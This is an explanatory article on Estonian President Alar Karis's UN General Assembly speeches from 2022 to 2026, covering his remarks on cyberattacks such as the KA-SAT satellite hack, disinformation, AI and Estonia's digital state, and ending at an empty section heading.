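# Alar Karis's UN General Assembly addresses on digital governance, AI and disinformation, 2022 to 2026

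## Karis, the general debate and Estonia's digital state

Alar Karis, President of Estonia from October 2021 to October 2026, spoke five times in the United Nations General Assembly's general debate, the yearly series of speeches in which each member state sets out its positions. He gave his speeches on 21 September 2022, 20 September 2023, 24 September 2024, 24 September 2025 and 23 September 2026. He spoke mostly about Russia's war against Ukraine, the UN Charter and Security Council reform, and briefly about cyberattacks, disinformation (false or misleading information spread on purpose), artificial intelligence and digital governance, by which he meant running public services and state records online.

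The typescripts of Karis's 2022, 2024 and 2025 speeches, all titled *Address by the President of the Republic of Estonia Alar Karis*, cover digital subjects briefly. Karis (2022) spent four sentences, about 65 words, on cybersecurity in a seventeen-page text. Karis (2024) gave AI a single clause. Karis (2025) included several consecutive paragraphs on schools, AI and software for governments, but only after discussing Ukraine, Gaza, UN reform and the climate. The United Nations (2025) summarises that speech in four paragraphs and mentions AI only in the last two sentences.

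### The president and his powers

Karis came to the presidency from outside party politics. Born in Tartu in 1958, he trained as a vet, became a molecular geneticist and worked in laboratories in Hamburg, London and Rotterdam before becoming a professor at the University of Tartu. He was rector of the Estonian University of Life Sciences from 2003 to 2007 and of the University of Tartu from 2007 to 2012. He then spent five years as auditor general, checking how the state spent its money, and ran the Estonian National Museum from 2018.

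Karis was not the first choice for president in 2021. The prime minister, Kaja Kallas, and the speaker of parliament, Jüri Ratas, jointly asked the lawyer Jüri Raidla to stand, but he declined, saying that a president should be competent in foreign policy and that he lacked the expertise, according to Daily Baltic's *Ratas and Kallas backing paved way for Karis's election* (2026). Parliament elected Karis on 31 August 2021, and he took office on 11 October, just too late for that year's general debate. Five years later he ruled out another candidacy for personal reasons, as Teraz.sk's *Estónsky prezident vylúčil ďalšiu kandidatúru z osobných dôvodov* (2026) reported. He gave his last General Assembly address after parliament had chosen his successor. Ülle Madise, the chancellor of justice, received 71 of parliament's 101 votes on 2 September 2026 and took the oath on 12 October, according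 to Xinhua's *Estonia's new president Ulle Madise sworn into office* (2026).

Estonia's president has little power over foreign policy. *Presidendi rollist Eesti välispoliitika kujundamisel*, an essay by Marko Mihkelson (2026), who chairs parliament's foreign affairs committee, describes how the constitution divides responsibility for it. The government conducts foreign relations. The prime minister attends the important international meetings, the foreign ministry runs daily diplomacy, and the committee debates strategy and monitors whether the government follows it. Under section 78 of the constitution, the president represents Estonia in international relations. He appoints ambassadors, but only on the government's proposal. He cannot commit troops or money on his own authority, or decide how Estonia votes at the UN.

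Karis has more power at home, because he can refuse to promulgate a law and send it back to parliament. He did so with 11 laws, according to Daily Baltic's *Karis leaves presidency popular, but foreign policy drew scrutiny* (2026).

Shortly before he left office, Karis told the public broadcaster ERR that he had felt excluded from shaping foreign policy and that the president should represent Estonia at NATO summits, according to Daily Baltic's *Karis wants president to represent Estonia at NATO summits* (2026). According to ERR's headline, he also said that it is hard to present other people's messages when left out. That remark is directly relevant to his UN speeches, since much of a president's role there is to present the state's message.

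Mihkelson answered that the complaint deserved serious discussion, and asked whether Estonia makes good enough use of all its institutions in foreign policy. He also held the president partly responsible, arguing that a president need not compete with the prime minister or set up a rival line, but should not wait to be told when to speak and on what. Mihkelson belongs to the Reform Party, which is in government, so he has some interest in looking for the remedy in the president's own initiative. Daily Baltic reported a different explanation from the journalist Erik Moora, who said Kallas drew so much international attention as prime minister that she inevitably overshadowed Karis. Moora rejected the claim that Karis had no interest in foreign policy.

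Karis's speeches in New York mostly state Estonian policy. When he told the Assembly in 2025 that Estonia supported a larger Security Council, or asked for votes for its candidacy to the Human Rights Council, he was stating positions of the Estonian state. Other passages can only be his own, as when he recalled in 2022 a visit to Ukraine two months after the invasion and said that he lacked words for what he had seen. The typescripts do not show who made the choices of emphasis, such as how much room to give to schools or software. A line on AI can reasonably be read as a position the Estonian state was willing to endorse. Reading it as Karis's private conviction is riskier, and it was certainly not a programme he had the power to carry out.

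### What a speech in the general debate can do

The general debate opens on a Tuesday in September, during the high-level week in New York, when heads of state also attend summits and side events. By custom Brazil speaks first and the United States, as host, second. After that, heads of state generally speak before prime ministers and ministers. Karis spoke on the second day every year except 2024, when he spoke on the first. The UN asks speakers to keep to fifteen minutes, but many run over.

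The general debate has a theme each year, but nobody enforces it. In *Remarks by Dennis Francis, President of the 78th session*, given the week before the 2023 debate, Francis (2023) said he had invited leaders to reflect on "Rebuilding Trust and Reigniting Global Solidarity". Speakers do not answer one another, though a delegation that objects to something may ask for a right of reply at the end of the day. Nothing comes to a vote.

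A speech in the general debate puts a state's position on record under the name of its highest representative, in a text that other governments can later quote back. The Assembly takes its decisions in other meetings, such as the one on 2 March 2022, when it voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw its troops from Ukraine. Leaders can also use the speech to ask for support. Karis announced Estonia's candidacy for the Human Rights Council in 2024 and asked for support a year later, and Estonia won the seat in October 2025. His speeches probably made little difference, because the Eastern European group had put forward two candidates for two seats.

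Attention is also scarce. The Associated Press' *They said it* (2026), which set out to quote some of the less prominent speakers, observed that certain voices dominate every year. Reporters who covered Karis focused on the war and the Security Council. The Baltic Times' *President Karis at UN General Assembly* opened its account of the 2022 address with Russia's abuse of the veto, the power of each of the Council's five permanent members to block a decision. Four years later, Ukrinform's *Президент Естонії в ООН закликав підвищити ціну агресії* (2026) led with his call to raise the price of aggression for Russia. Few people are likely to have come across the passages on technology unless they heard or read a whole speech.

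Besides his General Assembly address in September 2025, Karis was due to speak in the Security Council and at a summit on Crimea. He was also due to attend a meeting on how the UN chooses its secretary-general, which Estonia had convened with the International Peace Institute. The Baltic Times' *President Karis to call on world leaders at UN to strengthen cooperation* described that meeting as one of the week's most important for Estonia.

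### Estonia's digital state

When Karis did turn to technology, he could point to a state that had spent some twenty-five years moving its paperwork online. "We have built a digital, cyber-secure society", he told the Assembly in 2024. Most of Estonia's state services rely on two shared systems, one for digital identity and one for exchanging data. Such systems are called digital public infrastructure.

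Every resident has an eleven-digit personal code. Since 2002 the state has issued identity cards with a chip that holds two secret cryptographic keys. To log in to a website, the holder enters a PIN, and the chip uses one key to answer a challenge from the site. The site checks the answer against a public certificate, so the secret key never leaves the card. To sign a document, the holder enters a second PIN, which unlocks the other key. Estonian law has treated these signatures as equal to handwritten ones since 2000. Mobile-ID and Smart-ID let people log in and sign with a phone.

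X-Road, Estonia's data exchange layer, dates from 2001. The population register, health records, tax records and land register each stay with the body responsible for them, rather than in one central database. An agency that needs information held by another requests it over X-Road. Each organisation connects through a security server. The requesting organisation's server signs and encrypts the request, the other organisation's server checks the requester's identity and permission, and both keep a time-stamped log. The data then travel directly between the two organisations. The law forbids agencies to set up separate databases to collect the same information.

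Registering a birth shows how the parts fit together:

1. The hospital reports the birth electronically to the population register, and the newborn receives a personal code.
2. A parent logs in to the register with a digital identity, enters the child's name and signs. The other parent logs in and confirms.
3. The Social Insurance Board's system learns of the new entry over X-Road and works out which family benefits are due.
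4. The Board sends the parent an offer, a step that since 2019 has replaced the old application. The parent confirms it and the bank account, and the payments begin.

Nobody carries a birth certificate from one office to the next, and the logs show which agency looked up what.

For years Estonian officials said that 99% of public services were available online. Couples gained the option to apply for divorce online in December 2024, and e-Estonia, the state's showcase for its digital services, has since put the figure at 100%. This is a generous measure because it includes services that people can begin online but must complete in person, such as marriage. The European Commission, which scores how well online services work, gave Estonia about 96 out of 100 for services to citizens in its 2024 report on the EU's digital targets.

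Much of Estonia's digital state depends on the identity card, so a fault in the card affects almost every other part. In 2017 researchers found that a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian cards could have let an attacker calculate a card's secret key from its public one. The government knew of no misuse, but that November it suspended the certificates on the affected cards until holders updated them.

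### Why Estonia takes cybersecurity to the UN

Estonia's online services had come under attack ten years before that. In late April 2007 the government moved a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, from the centre of Tallinn to a military cemetery. Riots followed, and from 27 April attackers flooded Estonian websites with so much traffic that ordinary users could not get through, which is called a denial-of-service attack. Over about three weeks they hit parliament, ministries, newspapers and the largest banks. Some targets coped by blocking traffic from abroad, which kept their services running for people in Estonia but cut off everyone else.

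Estonian ministers blamed Russia for the attacks. Moscow denied involvement and refused to help with the investigation. An Estonian court convicted and fined one person, a student in Tallinn. Much of the traffic came from hijacked computers around the world, so tracing it could not establish who had given the orders. The timing and targets make a political motive clear, but nobody has publicly proved that the Russian state directed the campaign.

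As a small country, Estonia also needed diplomacy after the episode, because better defences would not settle which acts in cyberspace are unacceptable or get other governments to object when a state commits them. Estonian experts joined the UN groups that worked on such rules, including the one that agreed on eleven voluntary norms in 2015. One norm asks states not to damage another country's critical infrastructure.

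Estonia's first term on the Security Council, in 2020 and 2021, put it in a stronger position to press the matter. In March 2020 it joined Britain and the United States in raising Russian cyberattacks on Georgia behind closed doors in the Council. That May, when Estonia held the Council's rotating presidency, it organised an informal meeting on stability in cyberspace. It held the presidency again in June 2021, and on the 29th Kallas chaired an open debate by video link, the Council's first formal meeting devoted to cybersecurity. The formal status mattered to Estonia because it placed cybersecurity among the threats to peace for which the Council is responsible, whereas informal meetings are outside the Council's official proceedings. Russia argued that the discussion belonged in the General Assembly's working group, and the Council adopted no resolution.

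Karis had almost no part in this. He took office with less than three months of the Council term left, and the June 2021 debate took place under his predecessor, Kersti Kaljulaid. When Karis told the Assembly in 2022 that Estonia had been "vocal" on cybersecurity at the UN, he was referring to other people's work. He mentioned neither the 2007 attacks nor the Council seat.

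## 2022 and 2023: cyberattacks, false narratives and a speech almost without technology

In his first address, on 21 September 2022, Karis said Russia had shown in Ukraine how "state-provided malicious cyber tools" work alongside conventional weapons. He gave the example of Russia's attack on Ukraine's satellite communications, which he said had "served to prepare and facilitate" the invasion. He concluded that cybersecurity should be an essential part of the UN's work on peace and security.

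A break-in at a company's network is normally a matter for the police. Karis's reasoning, which he gave only briefly, seems to be that when a state breaks in to clear the way for its troops, the break-in is part of the attack, and the bodies that deal with armed attacks should deal with it too. He did not say what those bodies should do, and he proposed no new rule, investigation or penalty. Earlier in the speech he had described the Security Council as paralysed by Russia's veto, which would also stop a resolution condemning Russian cyberattacks.

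### Ignorance and false narratives

Karis made a separate argument about disinformation earlier in the speech, at the end of a passage on refugees. Estonia had taken in nearly 55,000 people from Ukraine, equal to about 4% of its population. It had created 1,000 extra places for refugee children by opening a new school, the Freedom School, and Estonian education companies were donating their products to schools in Ukraine. Karis said he was describing this because the future depends on what young people learn. He argued that they need to know the history of their nations to avoid the confusion caused by "active brainwash and disinformation", because ignorance makes it easy for an aggressor to spread "its false narratives".

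On this view, a lie works when its audience knows too little to reject it, so the remedy is education. Karis did not mention social media, broadcasters or AI. He also did not say whose ignorance he meant. He could have meant that of Russian citizens, or of the governments he had criticised a few minutes earlier for hesitating to take sides. Education is a slow remedy, and history lessons help only if the history is accurate. Seven months before the invasion, Vladimir Putin had published a long essay in which he used history to deny that Ukrainians were a separate people.

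Karis also rebutted the false claim that sanctions had disrupted food markets, though he did not call it disinformation. He blamed the war, citing stolen grain, burnt warehouses and ruined fields. Countering a falsehood with evidence is quicker than education, and perhaps better suited to an audience of diplomats.

Karis did not connect false narratives with cyberattacks, and between the two he spoke about Afghanistan, Xinjiang, climate change, food prices and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. He treated falsehood as a problem for schools and hacking as a problem for security policy. He could have presented them as parts of one campaign, citing, for example, the January 2022 attack in which hackers changed what visitors saw on Ukrainian government websites. The Baltic Times included the satellite attack in its summary of the speech but left out the false narratives.

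### How the attackers cut off KA-SAT

The KA-SAT satellite provides broadband to Europe and parts of the Middle East. Each customer's modem connects through it to a network on the ground. The American company Viasat had bought the broadband business in April 2021, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat, still ran the ground network from Italy.

The attackers targeted the system that manages the modems and left the satellite alone. Viasat published its first account, *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), five weeks later. Its head of information security, Mark Colaluca, added much more detail at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2023.

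The intrusion began on 23 February 2022 at a management centre in Turin, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. At about five in the afternoon, someone began trying to log in to the centre's VPN, an encrypted connection that lets administrators work on the network remotely, and succeeded after several failed attempts. The intruders then reached servers that showed them how many modems were online. A few hours later, they got into a server that delivered software updates to the modems and used it to send out a wiper, a program that destroys data. The wiper overwrote key data in each modem's flash memory, leaving the modem unable to rejoin the network.

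The attackers also flooded the network with traffic. At about 03:02 UTC on 24 February, Viasat detected a surge from modems inside Ukraine, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. Staff forced the hostile modems off the network, but others took their place. From about 04:15 UTC, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped out over about 45 minutes. Further flooding then hampered the repairs. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* reported that Viasat's servers at one point received more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so modems that lost their connection could not get it back. The attackers later singled out particular terminals. Colaluca thought they had specific targets but did not name the targets.

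It remains unclear how the intruders first got in. Viasat blamed a misconfigured VPN device in March 2022, but seventeen months later Colaluca said the company still did not know how they had gained access, though it had ruled out default passwords and a previously unknown software flaw.

The attack disabled between 40,000 and 45,000 modems on a network that served at most 120,000. It affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, and disrupted 5,800 wind turbines in Germany that relied on the network. Viasat found no sign that the attackers had reached customers' data, and said that a factory reset could restore the modems. But replacing them was often quicker, and the company had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones by the end of March.

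The effect on Ukraine's armed forces is harder to measure. They relied on Viasat for command and control and lost communications immediately, according to MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022). Viasat described the damaged part of the network as consumer-oriented and said that the government users it managed directly had kept their service. Both accounts could be true if Ukrainian units used ordinary connections bought through distributors, but neither shows how many units the attack cut off. Karis's claim that the attack helped the invasion is therefore well founded as a statement of the attack's purpose, but how much it helped is uncertain.

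Karis called the target "the satellite communications of Ukraine", although most of the disabled modems were in other countries. Mentioning the damage abroad would have strengthened his case, since it showed that a cyberattack on one country can harm states that are not at war.

### Attribution and the date

The EU, Britain, the United States and other allies publicly blamed Russia for the cyberattack on 10 May 2022, four months before Karis spoke. Agence Europe reported in *EU condemns Russian attack on Ukrainian satellites on 24 February* (2022) that this was the first time the EU had attributed a cyberattack to the Russian state. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it "almost certain" that Russia was responsible, according to the UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion*. Estonia's foreign minister, Eva-Maria Liimets,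 went further, saying there was high certainty that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, was behind the attacks, according to ERR News' *Estonia*.

These governments announced their conclusions without setting out the technical evidence, so outsiders have to take part of the case on trust. The attribution is still far firmer than anything Estonia had after the 2007 attacks. Kristina Walter of the US National Security Agency said her agency had spent months on it, partly to give policymakers a basis for sanctions.

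In its declaration, the EU also appealed to the UN's own standards, saying that Russia's behaviour was contrary to what all UN member states, including Russia, expected of one another in cyberspace. The full text, which Norway endorsed, is in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022). Karis could have made the same point, since Estonian experts had helped write the UN's voluntary norms, but he did not mention the norms.

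He also gave a different date. Karis placed the attack on 23 February, whereas Viasat, the EU, the British government and his own foreign minister all placed it on the 24th. Liimets had even called the date significant, because it was the day the full-scale invasion began. There are a few possible explanations:

- The intruders did start work on the 23rd, but Viasat made that public only in August 2023, eleven months after the speech. Karis would have needed private information.
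- The first surge of traffic, at 03:02 UTC on the 24th, came at 10:02 p.m. on the 23rd in New York and Washington. An American source could have given the local date.
- Karis or a speechwriter may simply have made a mistake.

Public evidence doesn't show which is right. The most accurate description is that the intrusion began on 23 February and the outage on 24 February. The EU's statement that the attack came an hour before the invasion is also approximate, since 03:02 UTC was 5:02 a.m. in Kyiv, about when the first Russian missiles struck.

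### An "open and safe digital society for all"

Karis returned to digital matters in the last paragraph of the 2022 address, saying that Estonia's development cooperation aimed to increase digital cooperation and "to create an open and safe digital society for all". He did not explain what such a society would look like or what Estonia would contribute to it.

Karis said more on the same day at a side event called "Accelerating the Future of Digital Cooperation". The Baltic Times' *All govts should keep up with future being digital* (2022) dates the event to the Wednesday of the high-level week, 21 September. Estonia organised it with Norway, Germany, the UN Development Programme, UNICEF and the World Bank. Other participants included Queen Máxima of the Netherlands, President Julius Maada Bio of Sierra Leone and Bill Gates.

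"The future is digital, whether we like it or not", Karis said, and he advised every government to keep up. He cited Estonia as evidence. After regaining independence, the country had few resources and had to build its institutions from scratch. He said digital technology had helped it save at least 2% of GDP a year, and he credited openness and digital services with strengthening democracy and reducing corruption.

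Estonia's experience alone is not enough to support that last claim. The country digitised its state while building independent courts, a free press and competitive elections, so it is hard to tell how much of its low corruption is due to software. A government without those institutions could use the same systems to watch its citizens. Karis partly allowed for this when he said Estonia supported a digital society that protects human rights and privacy.

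He also said Estonia was developing AI components to support its digital public services, though his speech to the Assembly that day did not mention AI. The Baltic Times gave no examples, but the state was then building Bürokratt, a network of chatbots meant to let people deal with public agencies by writing or speaking in ordinary language. Karis was describing AI as part of public administration, two months before the release of ChatGPT made it a subject of general political debate.

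### 2023: falsehood as a question of law

On 19 September 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, opened the general debate by recalling that when he raised AI in 2017, only two other leaders had used the term. "Now AI is on everyone's lips", he said, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA78* (2023). He promised an expert advisory body on AI and called again for a Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation and AI that UN members adopted a year later.

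Karis gave his 2023 address the next day and did not mention AI, cyberattacks or Estonia's digital services. He made only a passing reference to new technologies.

The war alone does not explain why Karis said so little about technology in 2023. Volodymyr Zelenskyy, whose country was fighting that war, had spoken the day before about war spreading into cyberspace and warned that AI could learn to fight long before it learned to help humanity. The Czech president, Petr Pavel, had raised the misuse of cyberspace and disinformation campaigns. Cyberattacks also remained a pressing problem for Estonia. According to a speech the Estonian president's office published about fifteen months into the war, denial-of-service attacks in the country rose by 300% in 2022.

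More likely, Karis wanted to make one argument and kept technology for another meeting. Before the week began, The Baltic Times' *President Karis to focus on Security Council reforms* reported that he would use the address to call for changes to the Council and the veto, and would join a discussion of science, technology and innovation at a separate summit.

The address kept to that plan. Karis argued that no country should have a veto if there is "even the slightest suspicion" that it has broken international law, as The Baltic Times' *President Karis* (2023) reported. He asked the Council to apply the clause of the UN Charter that requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting. The clause is narrower than his appeal suggests, because it covers only decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, not sanctions or military action. He also wanted seats shared more fairly among continents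 and regions, and those responsible for aggression, including permanent members of the Council, brought to justice.

As part of this legal argument, Karis accused Russia of fabricating a pretext for the war and objected to a member of the Security Council calling black white. A pretext matters in law because the Charter allows states to use force in self-defence, a right Russia invoked when it invaded. A state that invents a threat therefore claims a legal permission it does not have. If it also holds a veto, it can repeat the claim in the Council and block any decision that rejects it.

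In 2022 Karis proposed education as the remedy, so that fewer people would believe an aggressor. The following year he turned to voting rules and courts, so that an aggressor would face consequences even if some people believed it. The second remedy suits the General Assembly better, since its members can press for changes to how the UN works, but amending the Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council, including Russia.

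Karis also spoke in the Security Council that week, again without mentioning cyberattacks or AI. The Baltic Times' *President Karis* (2023), a separate article on that statement, reports that he accused Russia of holding the Council hostage. As he had a year earlier, he rebutted the claim about food and sanctions, pointing out that nobody had ever imposed sanctions on Russian food exports to third countries. He also described how Ukrainian children taken to Russia and Belarus were losing their identity in "re-education" camps. This example complicates his 2022 argument, because the aggressor was using education to impose its narrative.

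### The SDG Summit statement

On 18 September 2023, two days before his address, Karis spoke about technology at the SDG Summit, a meeting on the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members had set in 2015 and aimed to meet by 2030. The United Nations' *Programme & Statements SDG Summit* lists Estonia fourth among the speakers in a session on using science, technology, innovation and data to meet the goals.

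Bansard, Aguilar and colleagues (2023), in *SDG Summit*, summarise his statement in one sentence, reporting that Karis stressed Estonia's commitment to sharing its "e-experience" with the least developed countries and other partners, so that a digital approach centred on human rights would be open to everyone. He had said something similar at the side event a year earlier, although the summary does not mention AI.

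Other speakers at the session raised AI and disinformation. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, who chaired it with President William Ruto of Kenya, warned that AI reproduces sexist and racist content and called for a worldwide fight against disinformation. Liechtenstein's representative, who spoke shortly before Karis, wanted to use AI against disinformation, according to the United Nations' *World Leaders Adopt Sweeping Political Declaration* (2023), which does not quote Karis. He may have responded to either of them, but the surviving one-sentence summary records only his offer to share Estonia's experience of digital government with other countries.

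## 2024: AI enters the address and misinformation is called a weapon

Karis first mentioned artificial intelligence in a general debate speech on 24 September 2024, in the fifth sentence of his address. He wished for peace, nations safe from conquest, and a world "where AI serves and not hinders humanity". Those seven words were his only reference to AI in a text of about 2,000 words. He made no proposal, and did not say what harm he feared from AI, who should prevent that harm or whether Estonia wanted rules for AI.

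Others in the same debate said more about AI. Guterres named two existential threats, the climate crisis and the rapid advance of technology, particularly AI, according to Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence at 2024 United Nations*. US President Joe Biden spoke of "profound risks". Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, had also been more specific than Karis the day before, telling a meeting in New York that AI benefits humanity only if it takes human rights into account, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna in New York* (2024). Karis may have meant much the same, since he mentioned AI and freedom from oppression in one sentence. But hardly any government would object to his wording, so it reveals little about Estonian policy.

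Karis's office left AI and misinformation out of its press release on the speech. The release, which The Baltic Times printed two days later, covered the veto, Ukraine, the Middle East and Fit for Freedom, an Estonian initiative on international rules.

### The Summit of the Future

As in earlier years, Karis said more about technology at another meeting. On 22 September, UN members adopted the Pact for the Future at a summit that Guterres had convened to repair international cooperation. Africanews' *Russia declines to support UN's Pact for the Future* (2024) reported that the Pact lists 56 actions on matters from peacekeeping to development. Members adopted it by consensus and it does not bind them, according to Dialogue Initiatives' *An Uncertain Summit, Amidst an Uncertain Future for the UN*. The Global Digital Compact is one of its two annexes.

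Russia led a small group of countries that objected to the pact until the last minute, according to TAG24's *UN adopts pact promising to build "brighter future" for humanity*. They proposed an amendment saying that the UN may not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it.

In *Statement by the President of the Republic of Estonia*, delivered at the summit that day, Karis (2024) called the Pact a new guidebook but said he deeply regretted that "spoilers, led by Russia" had watered the text down considerably. He did not say which passages were weakened. Russia was not the only state with objections, and negotiators who need consensus have to give something to any state that holds out, so it is hard to judge how much of the weakening Russia caused.

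Two days later, in the general debate, he did not mention Russia's part in the negotiations. He said members should have been more ambitious but praised the Pact's "preciseness and sharpness", which is hard to reconcile with a text watered down considerably. Perhaps he wanted to criticise the negotiations while they were fresh, and then to persuade governments to carry out what they had agreed.

In the summit statement, Karis also asked for every effort, including more money and training, to close the digital divide, the gap between people who can use the internet and digital services and those who cannot. He singled out girls and women. Women are less likely than men to be online, and the difference is largest in the poorest countries. He said "thankfully" the Compact would serve as a guide. He did not mention AI or misinformation.

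The next day he chaired a discussion of the digital divide with Mohamed Muizzu, the president of the Maldives. *Summit of the Future Highlights* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) reports that Karis credited digital technology with making Estonia more open, and cited X-Road as software that other countries had adopted. Brazil's representative warned about the "exponential growth" of misinformation, misogyny and hate speech on social media. Russia's representative said that the country had developed more than 80 AI projects, in areas from transport fares to public security. In the report's summary, Karis discussed neither subject.

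### What governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, which Karis welcomed, contains the proposals on AI that his own speeches lacked. In it, governments agreed to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI policy, and to develop partnerships that would help countries build their own AI capacity. They promised only to consider options for a Global Fund on AI, although Euronews (2024) described the fund as something to which governments and companies should contribute, and quoted a commentator who thought it could offer training, computing time, models and data below market cost.

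The Assembly took another eleven months to settle the details of the panel and the dialogue. On 26 August 2025 it adopted a resolution that gives the panel 40 members and sets out how both bodies will work, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, launched the dialogue a month later. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* (2025), she called AI the newest in a line of revolutions that began with the printing press. The panel assesses research, and the dialogue lets governments and others compare their policies. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither can order a state or a company to do anything.

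The Compact also covers what UN documents call information integrity, meaning whether people can find accurate information and trust where it comes from. States committed to promoting access to independent and factual information to counter falsehoods, and to teaching people to judge what they see online. They called on technology companies to be more transparent about their systems and accountable for them, including content moderation (deciding which posts to remove or restrict). The Compact has no penalty for a company that ignores this request. Governments are due to review progress in 2027.

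### Misinformation as a weapon

In the general debate Karis approached false information as a matter of security. He called it misinformation, a word that also covers honest mistakes, but he was talking about a "systematic spread of lies", which is disinformation. The passage runs to little more than a hundred words. Put in logical order, the argument is as follows:

1. Russia exploits conflicts and feeds divisions in Africa, Europe, America and elsewhere, in order to weaken other societies.
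2. Misinformation is a "widely used weapon" for doing this.
3. It works partly because information now arrives in many digital forms and people live in "fragmented bubbles".
4. Terrorist groups and states with "neo-imperial" ambitions can gain from this.
5. The UN should therefore take such methods into account when it drafts resolutions, and education should teach people knowledge and critical thinking.

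In 2022 Karis had linked ignorance to false narratives and left the matter to schools. In 2024 he also treated false narratives as an issue of peace and security, as he had with cyberattacks two years earlier. This gives the UN a reason to act, but he did not say what a resolution should contain. The Security Council could not pass one against Russia, and a General Assembly resolution would not be binding. He also did not discuss the risk that governments could use international language against "lies" to justify silencing their critics.

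Karis also gave little evidence. He cited no example of a Russian falsehood in Africa or America, and did not try to show that the bubbles make people easier to deceive. The argument about education is easier to check, because researchers have tested it.

### Does education protect people from falsehoods?

The strongest evidence in Karis's favour comes from Bihar, India's poorest state. For *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) worked with a state agency to teach students aged 13 to 18 how to assess information. They randomly assigned 583 villages, with some 13,500 students, to one of two courses. Half of the villages received four 90-minute classes, spread over about fourteen weeks, on bias, sources, checking claims and talking to relatives who share falsehoods. The others received conversational English classes, so that students in both groups attended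 a course.

Afterwards the students judged eight health stories, half of them true. Those who had taken the course were better at telling true from false by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Amar and colleagues questioned 2,059 of the students again about four months later, and most of the gain had lasted, at 0.26 standard deviations. The students were also better at judging political stories, by 0.31 standard deviations, although the course had dealt only with health. This matters for Karis's argument because no course can cover every lie that a hostile state will invent.

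The trial measured survey answers, though, not what students shared or did. Overall, the course did not make students more willing to volunteer against misinformation in their communities. The researchers hired outside teachers and taught in well-equipped libraries, and they warn that ordinary public schools may not get the same results.

Shorter lessons have had weaker results. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (Nygren, Efimova and Gesser-Edelsburg, 2025) followed 459 students at a Swedish school. Some spent half an hour playing a game in which they acted as propagandists, others practised checking news online, and many also had lessons on false information within ordinary subjects. About three months later, none of this had produced a significant improvement, but the study could easily have missed a benefit as large as the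 one in Bihar. Nygren and colleagues had calculated that even 1,000 students would be enough to detect only effects of about 0.33 standard deviations or more, and the control group for the game and the checking exercise had only 79 students. The researchers also could not fully control the random assignment.

Karis asked for education "globally for everybody", which is broader than a media course, but general schooling may not be enough to protect people from misinformation. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged news headlines. People with more formal education were not reliably better at telling true headlines from false ones, and were slightly more inclined to believe both kinds. People who did well on a test of analytical thinking were much better at telling them apart. These results support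 Karis's argument about critical thinking but weaken the link he drew from it to education in general. All the participants were American adults, so the results are little evidence about children who get no schooling.

So sustained teaching of specific skills probably helps moderately, but it affects only the people who receive a lie. Karis blamed fragmented bubbles but did not mention the companies whose software selects what people see, or their duty to find and disclose organised campaigns. The governments that adopted the Compact two days earlier had at least asked companies to explain their moderation.

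### Fit for Freedom and an open Security Council

Estonia had proposed the Fit for Freedom agenda in 2023 as a programme for international discussion. Karis described three subjects for it: how to strengthen the UN Charter and the rules based on it, how to include all states and societies in decisions, and how to secure human rights for everyone. He said the central idea was simple: "the rules must apply". The agenda contains no new treaty or institution, and he thought political will mattered most. The same week, Estonia held a meeting on preserving the rules-based order with Liechtenstein, Guyana, Sierra Leone, Singapore and Kuwait, according to The Baltic Times' *Estonian president* (2024).

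Karis brought up technology under the second subject. He wanted all UN members to have better opportunities to engage with the Security Council and its subsidiary bodies, and said technology should help make the Council more accountable. He said hypocrisy and lies would have "shorter legs" with a more open working culture, adapting an Estonian proverb that a lie has short legs, meaning it does not get far.

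He did not name any technology. The UN already broadcasts the Council's public meetings, so the most useful change would probably be to give other members more information about closed meetings. A small state without a seat could then prepare its position earlier and challenge a false claim sooner. Better access to information can embarrass a government that lies, but the government can still use its veto, which does not depend on secrecy. Russia casts its vetoes in public, and since 2022 the Assembly has met to debate every veto.

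### The two coalitions

Karis presented Estonia's work in two groups of governments as part of the same effort. He said Estonia was chairing the Media Freedom Coalition that year and would chair the Freedom Online Coalition the next. Estonia was co-chair of the Media Freedom Coalition. It took up the position in July 2023, according to the coalition's announcement, and shared it with Germany from January 2024. Finland replaced Estonia in July 2025, when the coalition had 51 members, according to AIB's *Finland becomes co-chair of the Media Freedom Coalition* (2025).

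The Media Freedom Coalition tries to protect journalists and independent media. Its members may raise a threatened journalist's case confidentially with the government concerned, which the German Federal Foreign Office calls quiet diplomacy, or issue public statements. They also help countries reform laws that affect the press. In a joint statement that Estonia signed, the coalition urged all states to invest in media literacy, so Karis's emphasis on education had support from other governments. The coalition's work also fills a gap in his argument about misinformation, because people who know how to check a claim still need reliable reporting to check it against.

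The Freedom Online Coalition does similar work for human rights on the internet. Estonia was one of its 15 founding members in 2011, and by September 2024 it had 39 members. Governments use it to agree on positions before international negotiations and to respond together to internet shutdowns, surveillance and information manipulation. The coalition's priorities for Estonia's year as chair included AI that respects human rights and digital public infrastructure that does not exclude people or expose them to surveillance (Freedom Online Coalition, 2025). These aims are more specific than the clause on AI in Karis's address. But Russia belongs to neither coalition, and neither can compel a government to change its conduct.

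### Free societies as well-maintained software

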